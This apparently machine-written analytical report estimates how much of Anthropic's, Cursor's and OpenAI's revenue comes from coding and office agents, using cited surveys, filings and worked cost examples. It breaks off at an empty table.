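Anthropic's *Economic Index* sorts samples of customers' conversations by type of work. In the September 2025 edition, coding made up 36% of use on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Computer and mathematical tasks, a slightly wider category, made up 44% of API traffic. Claude Code's run rate was about $500 million at the time, so both figures predate most of its growth.

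They also count tasks, and tasks bring in very different amounts of money. Suppose 44 of 100 API tasks are coding, and six of those are agent jobs that each take 40 calls and bring in $1.50 with caching. If all the other tasks are single answers at 1.4 cents, coding brings in 92% of the revenue. But other work can use agents too. If four of the 56 non-coding tasks are also agent jobs at $1.50, coding's share of revenue falls to 59%, though it still makes up 44% of tasks.

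The connection between use and revenue is even weaker on Claude.ai, where many conversations are with people who pay nothing or a flat fee. Better models can also lower coding's share of conversations without reducing the amount of coding done, because a programmer who gets working code on the first attempt doesn't need to come back to have it repaired. Debugging had fallen by 2.9 percentage points as a share of use, and Anthropic suggested that people might be getting more of what they wanted in a single exchange.

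### The Menlo Ventures survey

In November 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make buying decisions at American enterprises. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023, and 54% of spending in the coding category. AllMind cautions that Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, is an interested party. The survey also predates most of Anthropic's growth and covers only American companies.

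The 54% is Anthropic's share of the coding market and doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding. PitchBook attributes what looks like the same number to Claude Code alone, but Anthropic's share would presumably also include Claude models that programmers use through other companies' tools.

If both of the survey's percentages measure spending, coding's share of Anthropic's enterprise revenue is roughly 1.35 times coding's share of all enterprise spending on models (54 divided by 40). Suppose American enterprises spend $100 on models, $30 of it for coding. Anthropic receives $40 in all, including $16.20 for coding (54% of the $30), so coding is about 41% of its enterprise revenue. If $50 of the $100 is for coding, the share is about 68%.

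PitchBook considers this dependence a risk. If businesses stopped increasing their spending on coding, or spread it across specialized tools, Anthropic's revenue base would narrow before the company had built up other sources of revenue. But PitchBook also argues that Claude Code is hard to replace, because customers have built it into the systems they use to test and release software and to show that they comply with regulations. It estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months and expects switching costs to last longer.

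If PitchBook is right, Anthropic would lose fewer customers from a modest limit on Claude Code than the ease of trying a rival's model suggests. Customers who build directly on the API are probably less attached to Anthropic, since many already split their work between it and OpenAI.

### A range for coding's share of revenue

The most reliable starting point for estimating revenue from coding is the split between metered and subscription revenue, which was 79% to 21% in the first nine months of 2026. The share of each that comes from coding is an assumption. Coding here means writing, testing, fixing and reviewing software, through Claude Code or any other product that runs on Claude.

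| Case | Coding's share of metered revenue | Coding's share of subscription revenue | Coding's share of all revenue | Coding revenue over nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45% | 30% | 42% | $13.9 billion |
| Middle | 60% | 45% | 57% | $18.9 billion |
| High | 75% | 60% | 72% | $23.9 billion |

The low case bases coding's share of metered revenue on its 44% share of API traffic in the *Economic Index*. Coding jobs tend to use more tokens than other tasks, so their share of revenue should be higher than their share of traffic, unless office agents have grown much faster than coding since September 2025. The high case leaves a quarter of metered revenue for everything else businesses do with Claude, including customer service, legal work and data analysis, which together probably don't bring in much less than that.

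For subscriptions, the 30% figure is slightly below coding's share of use on Claude.ai because office staff use some business seats for other work. The 60% figure would fit if programmers buy most of the $100 and $200 Max plans.

The estimates for Claude Code provide a check on the low and high cases. If the product brings in 18% to 28% of revenue, the low case needs another 14 to 24 percentage points from API sales to other coding tools, private coding agents and chat. That seems plausible if some of Anthropic's largest customers are coding tools. The high case needs 44 to 54 points from those sources, so they would have to earn more than one and a half times as much as Claude Code, unless Claude Code has grown much faster since February than either projection assumes.

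Coding therefore plausibly earns 40% to 70% of Anthropic's revenue, and the public figures fit the lower half of that range better. Changing coding's assumed share of metered revenue by ten percentage points moves the total by about eight points, while the same change to its assumed share of subscription revenue moves the total by about two. Most of the uncertainty would disappear if Anthropic published coding's share of metered revenue, even without the subscription figure.

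## Cursor: a coding tool that buys and builds models

Cursor is a code editor with a coding agent inside it. Users choose which company's model to use, and Cursor pays that company. This makes it a large customer of Anthropic and OpenAI, while its product competes with their coding agents. Michael Truell and three classmates from MIT founded the company in 2022 and launched the editor in March 2023, according to Bao's *How AI Coding Star Cursor Got Here*, an article in Chinese.

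SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Moon (2026) puts the price at $60 billion in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, and Sacra reports in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* that SpaceX paid in its own shares. On November 30, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

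Cursor's plans start at $20 a month, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and include a limited amount of model use. *Cursor Reached $60 Billion but Still Hasn't Escaped the Model Makers*, a July article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, put the number of paying users in the millions. Even with three million, the $2.7 billion run rate reported around that time would average $75 a month per user, so many customers must be paying far more than the minimum.

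### Revenue from 2024 to 2026

The figures below are run rates. The first three come from Sacra and the others from Bao, who relies on other outlets' reporting.

| Date | Cursor's run rate |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | $65 million |
| February 2025 | $100 million |
| April 2025 | $200 million |
| End of 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| February 2026 | About $2 billion |
| Mid-2026 | $2.7 billion |

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had annualized revenue of $400 million in November 2024 by Sacra's estimate, six times Cursor's. It is hard to tell how much of Cursor's growth came at Copilot's expense without an equally good recent figure for Copilot.

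Cursor's growth slowed in 2026. Its run rate rose by about a third between February and mid-year, while Anthropic's more than tripled between February and late May. Claude Code had overtaken Cursor by February, and Bao describes developers announcing on social media that they had cancelled Cursor to use Claude Code. Most of the growth in demand for AI coding therefore did not appear in Cursor's sales.

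Some investors expected Cursor to pass $7 billion by the end of 2026, but no newer figure has appeared. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* notes that Cursor's announcement of the sale contained no figures, and SpaceX reports Cursor's revenue as part of a much larger business called Super Intelligence. That business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) divides this into $538 million from advertising and $7.022 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", which covers everything else.

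SpaceX owned Cursor for about the last 47 days of the quarter. Cursor would have added about $350 million in that time at a run rate of $2.7 billion, or about $900 million at a run rate of $7 billion. It therefore probably accounted for 5% to 13% of the solutions and infrastructure line.

### Where a subscriber's money goes

Suppose a programmer pays Cursor $20 a month and gives its agent jobs like the 40-call example above, which costs $1.50 at Opus 5.5's list prices with caching. Suppose also, for the table, that the plan covers every job and Cursor pays Anthropic the list price. Real plans limit the included use, and a buyer of Cursor's size may get a discount.

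| Jobs in a month | Programmer pays Cursor | Cursor pays Anthropic | Left for Cursor's other costs | Cursor's and Anthropic's revenue added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on Opus 5.5 | $20 | $15.00 | $5.00 | $35.00 |
| 21 on Opus 5.5 | $20 | $31.50 | –$11.50 | $51.50 |
| 21 on Cursor's own model | $20 | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

The programmer spends $20 in every row, but the two companies' combined revenue ranges from $20 to $51.50. In the second row, Cursor's investors pay for part of the programmer's work, and Anthropic books their money as revenue.

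The same problem arises when adding the companies' total revenues. In February 2026, Anthropic's run rate was about $14 billion and Cursor's about $2 billion, or $16 billion together. If Cursor was passing half of its revenue to Anthropic, that total counts $1 billion twice, and customers were spending about $15 billion. Cursor's payments to OpenAI overlap with OpenAI's revenue in the same way. The sum of Cursor's and Claude Code's revenue is a reasonable measure of what programmers spend on the two tools, because Claude Code's revenue doesn't include Cursor's payments to Anthropic.

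Since SpaceX acquired Cursor, some of the money Cursor pays Anthropic may return to SpaceX. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists those rentals in the same Super Intelligence business that now contains Cursor. If a programmer pays SpaceX $100 for Cursor, SpaceX pays Anthropic $70 for Claude, and Anthropic spends $30 of that on SpaceX's computers, the two companies report $200 of revenue from $100 of customer spending, with $130 reported by SpaceX and $70 by Anthropic.

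### Cursor's margins and its payments to Anthropic

Bao reports that Cursor's gross margin was persistently negative, meaning that Cursor spent more on serving customers than they paid. By July 2026 the margin had improved, which TMTPost attributes to cost cuts and Cursor's own models.

Cursor does not publish what it pays each developer. Bao cites, secondhand, an employee who said Cursor accounted for 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue in its early days. That share is hard to reconcile with the two companies' sales. Anthropic earned an average of $32 million a month in 2024, and Cursor was earning about $5.4 million a month that November. To account for that share of Anthropic's average revenue, Cursor would have had to spend about two and a half to three times its own revenue on Claude. The gap was even wider in the first half of 2025. The employee may have been thinking of a narrower category,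 such as API sales for coding.

At a run rate of $2.7 billion, Cursor would have earned about $2 billion from January to September 2026, equal to 6% of Anthropic's revenue in that period. This is a rough ceiling on what Cursor paid Anthropic. The actual amount was probably well below that because Cursor also paid other developers, unless its sales rose sharply in the summer or it was still spending far more than it earned. Cursor alone therefore cannot account for the 14 to 24 percentage points that the low estimate of coding's share of Anthropic's revenue requires from outside Claude Code.

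### Building on a Chinese model

Cursor had reason to worry about depending on Anthropic. According to Bao, Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial product. Anthropic had also cut off Windsurf, another coding start-up, while Windsurf was negotiating its sale. On January 5, 2026, Truell told an urgent all-staff meeting that Cursor had to build its own models.

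Cursor must have started some of this work before the meeting, because it released an in-house model, Composer 1.5, soon afterward, in February. It built the next version from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and train it further. Cursor first trained Kimi on more data, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The tasks imitated real Cursor sessions. Cursor also trains the model on users' reactions, and can release an improved version several times a day.

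Composer 2.5 followed in May, again built on Kimi K2.5. It trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor attributes 85% of the computing that went into the model to its own training. Computing is a poor measure of where a model's abilities come from, so this figure doesn't support Bao's claim that Cursor did 85% of the work and Kimi is a small part of the finished product. Without Moonshot's model, Cursor might have needed far more than the other 15% to reach the same result, since it would also have had to work out how to build one.

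Cursor published these comparisons with the leading models of the time. The scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the first two tests come from the models' developers. CursorBench is Cursor's own test.

| Test | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual (fixing software in several languages) | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
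| CursorBench, default settings | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |
| CursorBench, rivals' higher-effort settings | – | 64.8% | 64.3% |

Composer 2.5 was about level with Opus 4.7 on all three, but well behind GPT-5.5 on command-line work. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third among coding agents, behind higher-effort versions of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that were estimated to cost roughly 10 to 60 times as much.

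How much customers save with Composer 2.5 depends heavily on how they use it. It costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, an eighth of Opus 5.5's prices. But its discount on repeated input is smaller, at 60% compared with the 90% assumed for Opus. With caching, the 40-call job therefore costs $0.47 on Composer, a little under a third of the $1.50 on Opus 5.5. On a faster version of Composer, priced at $3 and $15, the job also costs $1.50. These figures assume both models use the same number of tokens, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

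Cursor is one of several American companies that have built on Chinese models. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees also named Airbnb and DoorDash, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

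Cursor may be able to leave Kimi sooner than that. It was already working with SpaceX on a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times as much total computing. A company that has built Kimi into many internal systems would find it harder to leave than one that offers its users a choice of models.

### How far Cursor has changed suppliers

Just over four months after Truell's meeting, Cursor had a model it was willing to make the default for its users, as it announced on its forum. By November it seems to have switched models again, since most of the demonstrations on its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, ran on SpaceX's Grok 4.7.

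Few buyers could repeat this. Cursor had a lot of data on how programmers use agents, and from April a partnership with SpaceX gave it computing power. The agreement also gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion instead. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) predicted that the purchase would go ahead if Cursor trained a competitive coding model on SpaceX's machines, so Cursor had a strong incentive to replace its model suppliers. But an ordinary software company doesn't need to train a model, because it can subscribe to Cursor and send its work to Composer.

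Cursor has also made it easier for individuals to switch from Claude Code. Its terminal tool has a command that copies a user's Claude Code settings, including permissions and connections to other software, according to KIberblick's *Cursor wird Grok Build* (2026). The command does not remove the company-wide testing and compliance arrangements that PitchBook considers Claude Code's main protection.

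Cursor still sells its rivals' models. The November home page also showed Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at work, and the terminal tool gained support for models from Anthropic and Google when SpaceX renamed the product. OpenAI announced in August that it would end Cursor's access on November 12, but it has extended the deadline without setting a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Programmers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models, as Ehsan (2026) argues in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. If it dropped the strongest outside models, some of those programmers would presumably leave.

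Cursor does not publish how its users divide their work between models. It recommends Composer 2.5 for everyday planning and development, large volumes of routine changes, and long jobs with hundreds of tool calls. The benchmark results suggest that the strongest models are best kept for difficult command-line work and problems that justify a higher-effort setting.

The cost of a programmer's time also favors Opus. Composer saves $1.03 on the 40-call job, which equals 37 seconds of work by a programmer who costs an employer $100 an hour, so Opus is the better buy if it saves even a minute of checking or repair. The saving matters more when agents run hundreds of jobs in the background and nobody is waiting for them. Cursor is encouraging this kind of use with a feature, launched in September, that can keep track of a project for months and assign tasks to thousands of agents, as Lindh explains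 in *Introducing Projects*. Long unattended work may therefore be among the easier kinds for a cheap model to win on price, provided that finding and fixing its mistakes doesn't cost more than it saves on tokens.

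## Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work: agents for office work

Anthropic and OpenAI sell office agents, called Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work, that carry out multi-step work across documents, applications and company data. Both grew out of coding agents. After Anthropic released Claude Code, people who didn't program began using it to organize folders, remove duplicate files and write spreadsheet formulas, according to Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026). The terminal, a text-only window for typing commands, deterred others, so Anthropic gave the same kind of agent a chat interface. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also attracted office workers. By July 2026, more than 5 million people were using it each week, and more than 1 million were using it for work other than software development, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

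### Updating a forecast from company files

Suppose an analyst keeps a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's annual profit. Every month, three regional offices save their results to a shared drive. The analyst copies the figures into the spreadsheet, checks them and makes slides that explain what changed.

A chatbot can help with parts of this. The analyst can upload a report and ask a question about it, but still has to choose every step and copy the answer into the spreadsheet.

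An office agent can do most of the job from one instruction. The analyst first connects it to the shared drive and to email, then asks it to update the forecast with September's results and draft the slides. The agent then works in the same loop of requests and results as a coding agent. The job might go like this:

1. The agent lists the files on the drive and opens the three regional reports.
2. It copies their figures into the September column.
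3. It compares the total with the accounting system's and finds a difference of $40,000.
4. It searches the analyst's email and finds that one office sent a corrected report.
5. It replaces the figure, recalculates the forecast and writes the slides.
6. It asks the analyst for approval before sending anything to the finance director.

If this takes 40 calls with the same token counts as the coding example, it also costs $1.50 at Opus 5.5's list prices with caching.

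Mistakes in office work are harder to catch than mistakes in code, though. A coding agent can run tests and keep working until they pass. The checks available for a spreadsheet are weaker. Comparing totals would reveal a mistyped figure, but if the agent had used a draft budget instead of the approved one, the totals would still add up, so someone who knows the company has to look at the result.

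Office agents can now work for long periods and start tasks on their own. OpenAI's earlier browser agent tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT Work can work on a project for hours. It can also start without being asked, for example to revise a presentation whenever feedback arrives by email.

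Limits on long unattended work would therefore affect office agents as well as coding agents, though how much depends on the limit. A one-hour limit would hardly affect the presentation job, which is short, but requiring a person to approve each job before it starts would remove most of its value.

### Release dates and prices

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Fortune (2026) described the preview as a file management agent and essentially a user-friendly version of Claude Code. Cowork reached the web and mobile phones on July 7, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Anthropic says most Claude Cowork use is business work not coding* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work two days later. In April, it had introduced workspace agents, which a team could build once and share.

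Neither product has its own price. Cowork is available to all Claude users, and ChatGPT Work draws on the usage included in a customer's ChatGPT plan, as Codex does. Longer jobs use more of that allowance. OpenAI put ChatGPT Work in its desktop app for every plan, including the free one. The web and mobile versions went first to the Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans. Companies can set spending limits for groups of employees and review requests for more credits.

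Sacra reports that in September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with the Claude chat application, starting with Pro and Max subscribers. A user can now move from a simple question to a long task in the same conversation. This makes it even harder to tell how much revenue comes from office agents and how much comes from ordinary chat.

### Seats, active use and revenue

Evidence that companies are adopting office agents includes how many people have access, how many use the product, and how much customers pay. These measures are easy to confuse.

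The largest published figure for access is for the consulting firm Deloitte, which has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. The figure doesn't show how many of them use Cowork, or Claude at all. At $20 a month each, 470,000 seats would bring in about $113 million a year, or 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Deloitte's price is not public, and charges for usage could add a lot to the seat fees.

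Anthropic sampled 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 11 to 31, 2026, and an automated system sorted them by type of work. The sessions came from more than 600,000 organizations, so at least that many used Cowork in those three weeks. The sample can't show total use or growth, because Anthropic capped the number of sessions it collected per hour.

| Type of work | Share of sampled Cowork sessions |
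|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| Running software and infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |
| Document processing | 4.1% |
| Sales | 4.0% |
| Legal and compliance | 1.3% |
| Customer support | 0.8% |

The first category is so large partly because it includes finance and human resources, which have no categories of their own. About 16% of sessions involved building or running software, so some of Cowork's revenue should arguably be counted as coding revenue.

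Anthropic also told investors that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point," as Rijo quotes the filing. The comparison favors Cowork, because Anthropic had far more customers when it launched Cowork than when it launched Claude Code. The company earned more in the first quarter of 2026, when Cowork appeared, than in all of 2025.

Cowork would also have brought in only a small share of Anthropic's revenue if it had matched Claude Code's early growth. Claude Code reached a run rate of $1 billion about nine months after its release. At that pace, Cowork would have reached $1 billion in October 2026, or just over 1% of Anthropic's total of about $81 billion. If it had earned three times as much as Claude Code at the same age, its share would still have been under 4%.

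Anthropic also told investors that the share of its large customers using both its developer platform and its own applications rose from about 30% to over half. This shows that companies that once bought only API access are now buying applications too. But those applications include Claude Code, so a bank that gave it to its programmers would count even if nobody there used Cowork.

OpenAI has disclosed less. The 1 million people using Codex outside software development were doing so before ChatGPT Work existed, and OpenAI did not report how many of them paid. OpenAI says nearly all of its own teams use ChatGPT Work and Codex, but its employees don't pay for them. Neither company appears to have published seat sales or revenue for its office agent.

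### The case that office agents will match coding

Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, expects Cowork to reach a wider market than Claude Code. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Predicts Demand for Cowork Agent to Dwarf Claude Code* (2026), he argues mainly that engineers make up only 2% to 5% of staff at an average large company, and Cowork is for the rest.

Office workers spend much less on Claude than programmers do, so a wider market doesn't guarantee more revenue. The table uses an invented company with 1,000 employees to show how widely office workers would have to adopt agents to make up for their lower spending. It assumes that every engineer uses a coding agent and that each office user spends $75 a month, slightly more than the average for Claude Enterprise users who don't use Claude Code.

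| Monthly spending per engineer | Share of other staff needed if 5% are engineers | Share of other staff needed if 2% are engineers |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 21% | 8% |
| $1,000 | 70% | 27% |
| $2,000 | More than 100% | 54% |

In the first row, office work could plausibly match coding within a few years. In the last row, it could match coding only at a company with very few engineers, unless office users began to spend more.

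Smith's percentages also describe the average large company, but most coding revenue probably comes from other kinds of companies. At a software company where half of the staff are engineers, each of the others would have to spend as much as an engineer to match the engineers' total. When a company such as Cursor buys Claude for its own customers, its payments to Anthropic depend little on how many people it employs.

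Anthropic already earns money from office work outside Cowork. If coding brings in 42% to 72% of its revenue, the range estimated from Claude Code's figures, everything else brought in roughly $9 billion to $19 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That includes ordinary chat, customer service and the tools that other companies build for lawyers, accountants and insurers. Some of those tools are also office agents, so office agents as a whole could already earn several times as much as Cowork.

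### Lorica's objection

Lorica doubts that office work will follow the same path as coding. Companies may build more software when it becomes cheaper to produce, but processing insurance claims or reviewing contracts faster may only reduce the amount of work.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and an agent handles each one for $1.50. The insurer pays $15,000. If token prices fall by half, it pays $7,500, because cheaper processing doesn't increase the number of claims. A software team that gives its agents 10,000 jobs a month at the same initial price also pays $15,000. But the team has many more features it would like to build, and if the lower price leads it to order 25,000 jobs, its bill rises to $18,750.

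This argument is stronger on how large the market can become than on how fast it will grow at first. An insurer that has just started using agents goes from paying nothing to paying $15,000, and most companies are still at an early stage. Anthropic tells investors that knowledge workers generate more than $40 trillion of economic value each year. As Lorica notes, that is not the revenue available to AI developers, but a developer could grow for a long time on a small fraction of it.

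Some office work also differs from insurance claims. Legal work, document processing and customer support together made up only about 6% of the sampled Cowork sessions. Content creation made up 16%, and a marketing team that can produce campaigns cheaply may well produce more of them. Business operations include both kinds of work. A company closes its monthly accounts twelve times a year whatever the cost, but it might update its forecasts weekly instead of monthly if that became cheaper. The Cowork sample probably understates the share of claims processing and similar work, since a large insurer would be more likely to build its own system on the API.

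Even when the number of tasks is fixed, a developer can earn more if its agents do more of each one. The insurer's agent might at first only summarize claims, then later also contact repair shops, check the policy and prepare the payment. If this takes 80 calls instead of 40, each claim costs $4.25 and the monthly bill rises from $15,000 to $42,500. Lorica says Anthropic is betting that agents will take on longer and more complex workflows, and considers Cowork an important test of that bet.

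If Lorica is right about claims and contracts, growth in office revenue depends more on long agent jobs than growth in coding revenue does, because insurers, unlike programmers, could not keep spending more by ordering more short jobs. A limit on how much an agent may do without a person would therefore cost Anthropic little office revenue today but could cost it much of the growth it expects.

### Completion rates and returns

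Whether companies will pay for longer jobs depends on how often agents get them right. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a success rate for its office agent. Anthropic's sample shows what people asked Cowork to do, but not whether it succeeded.

A rough calculation shows why the success rate matters more than the token price. Suppose the analyst costs the company $60 an hour and needs three hours to update the forecast by hand. With an agent, the analyst spends 45 minutes checking the result, so the company saves $135 of the analyst's time and pays $1.50 for tokens, a net saving of $133.50. Doubling the token price would reduce that saving by only $1.50. But if one update in twenty contains an error that the analyst misses and that costs $500 to fix, the average saving falls to $108.50. If one in four does, it falls to $8.50.

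The published success stories come mostly from sellers and their customers. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Work cut the time its finance team takes for month-end close and forecasting from days to hours. A marketing executive at Zapier, which makes automation software, says it revealed seven figures of potential sales. Those sales may not become revenue, and OpenAI doesn't say how many hours its finance team spent checking the results.

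Broader evidence is less encouraging. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. The survey covered AI in general, so it can't show whether office agents did better or worse than coding agents. Many of the companies also probably bought their AI tools before Cowork and ChatGPT Work became widely available. Savings are a poor measure of value for a company that uses AI to do more work with the same staff.

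A consultant also told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. This secondhand claim is hard to believe, because the sum would be about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter.

Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported in June that a growing number of businesses were reducing their spending on OpenAI and Anthropic or asking for clearer returns. Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all of its traffic from Claude to cheaper models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the following quarter, so spending by other customers more than offset these losses. The share of that growth that came from office work is unknown.

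### Spellbook and the conflict with customers

Anthropic's office agents compete with some of the companies that buy its models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) described this competition as a threat in June. Anthropic told investors in October that it may compete with such companies "from time to time" in "select categories," according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026).

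Spellbook, the contract-review company, had relied heavily on Claude. Jordan Weir, a senior engineer there, says in an Anthropic case study that Claude models were often so far ahead that "I pushed a lot of features into the Anthropic bucket." In May 2026, Anthropic released legal plugins for Claude. The contract plugin reads an agreement, rates confidentiality agreements green, yellow or red, and drafts changes to request (Hassid, 2026, *Claude for Legal*). It is included in the existing $20 and $100 plans.

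By November, Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to the Forbes report that Sacra cites. The amount is not public. The move cannot have taken much more than six months, and it was probably easier because Spellbook already had a way to test possible replacements. Its engineers use Anthropic's Fable model to generate criteria, have legal experts review them, and then look for other models that come close to the same behavior. One of their tests gives a model the same contract and prompt ten times in a row.

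After moving to OpenAI, Spellbook still had a supplier with its own legal product. In September, OpenAI had announced a version of its best model designed for legal work (*Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). It sells this version to law firms and to legal software companies such as Harvey and Legora, which can build it into their products. Microsoft followed in October with more than 20 legal skills for its Copilot assistant, including contract review. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts Microsoft as the fourth AI giant in five months to build legal tools.

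If a legal software company like Spellbook had been spending $100,000 a month on the API and left, Anthropic would have to sell 5,000 new $20-a-month subscriptions to replace that revenue. Lawyers who already subscribed would add revenue only if they moved to a larger plan or paid for extra use.

The same conflict could affect how a developer limits its agents. Anthropic might allow long unattended jobs only in its own applications, where it can control which tools the agent uses and when it must ask for approval. That would preserve more revenue than banning such jobs. But software companies that buy its models through the API would then be competing with a supplier whose product could do things theirs could not, and they would have a stronger reason to leave than Spellbook had.

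## OpenAI: from ChatGPT subscriptions to business customers

At the start of 2026, OpenAI earned most of its revenue from consumers who subscribed to ChatGPT, but by the third quarter businesses were paying it about as much. Businesses buy much of the long work by AI agents that worries safety advocates, while most consumers ask ChatGPT for advice, information and help with writing. The shift therefore changes how much revenue OpenAI would lose by holding back its models' capabilities.

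### The 2025 accounts

OpenAI is privately owned and has not published its accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 and that the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion. The figures below come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, except for other costs, which are the total minus the named lines.

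| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Cost of revenue (mainly running the models for users) | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Other costs | $0.91 billion | $1.58 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

OpenAI's cost of revenue fell from 72 cents per dollar of sales in 2024 to 57 cents in 2025. In both years, research and development alone cost more than the company earned. Without that spending, OpenAI would still have lost $1.7 billion in 2025, partly because sales and marketing costs had grown fivefold.

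Because OpenAI spends so much on research, some kinds of restraint would save it money. A tenth of its 2025 research spending was $1.9 billion, or 15% of revenue. If OpenAI had cut research spending by a tenth by training fewer or smaller models, it could have lost that much revenue without increasing its operating loss, assuming its computing contracts would have let it buy less computing power.

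About half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which is an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing. Microsoft and another investor, the Japanese company SoftBank, together accounted for $1.17 billion of OpenAI's revenue, or 9%.

TechSpot puts OpenAI's net loss at nearly $39 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors puts it at $60.4 billion. Both attribute much of the loss to changes in the value of investors' stakes. The operating loss, on which they agree, is a better guide to what the business costs to run.

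### Consumers, seats and the API in 2025

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told shareholders in August 2026 that "we entered the year at 60-40", meaning 60% of revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* cites someone at the meeting for the quote. If that split held for all of 2025, consumers brought in about $7.8 billion and businesses about $5.2 billion.

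OpenAI does not appear to have broken down its business revenue between seats and the API. It had 5 million business seats in August 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Sarah Friar* (2025). The estimate below assumes that it had 5 million all year, at an average price of $25 to $60 per seat per month.

| Source of revenue | Estimate for 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $7.8 billion | 60% |
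| Business seats | $1.5 billion to $3.6 billion | 11% to 28% |
| API and other business sales | $1.6 billion to $3.7 billion | 12% to 29% |

Even the top of the last range is far below the 79% of revenue that Anthropic gets from metered use. In 2025, a limit that made agents use fewer tokens would therefore have affected a much smaller share of OpenAI's sales than of Anthropic's.

### When business revenue passed consumer revenue

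OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, and by almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion; its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the two quarters (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI therefore spent $2.09 for each dollar it earned in the third quarter, down from about $2.50 in the second.

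Accounts differ on when OpenAI's revenue from businesses overtook its revenue from consumers. Friar told shareholders on August 14 that this had already happened, months ahead of plan. In November, she described the two as equal, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *OpenAI's Third-Quarter Revenue Rises Nearly 50% to $10 Billion* (2026, in Chinese). Blake (2026) says in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that businesses passed half of revenue during the third quarter.

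The growth rates Friar gave in November help show when business revenue overtook consumer revenue. From the second quarter to the third, business revenue doubled and consumer revenue rose by 20%, while total revenue went from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. If second-quarter business revenue was B billion dollars, then 2B + 1.2 × (6.7 – B) = 10, so B is about 2.45. Business revenue was therefore about $4.9 billion in the third quarter, still slightly less than the $5.1 billion or so from consumers.

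Friar also said that total revenue rose 20% from June to July and business revenue rose 32%. The monthly figures below are invented, but they match all of these growth rates and the quarterly totals.

| Month of 2026 | Business | Consumer | Total | Business share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
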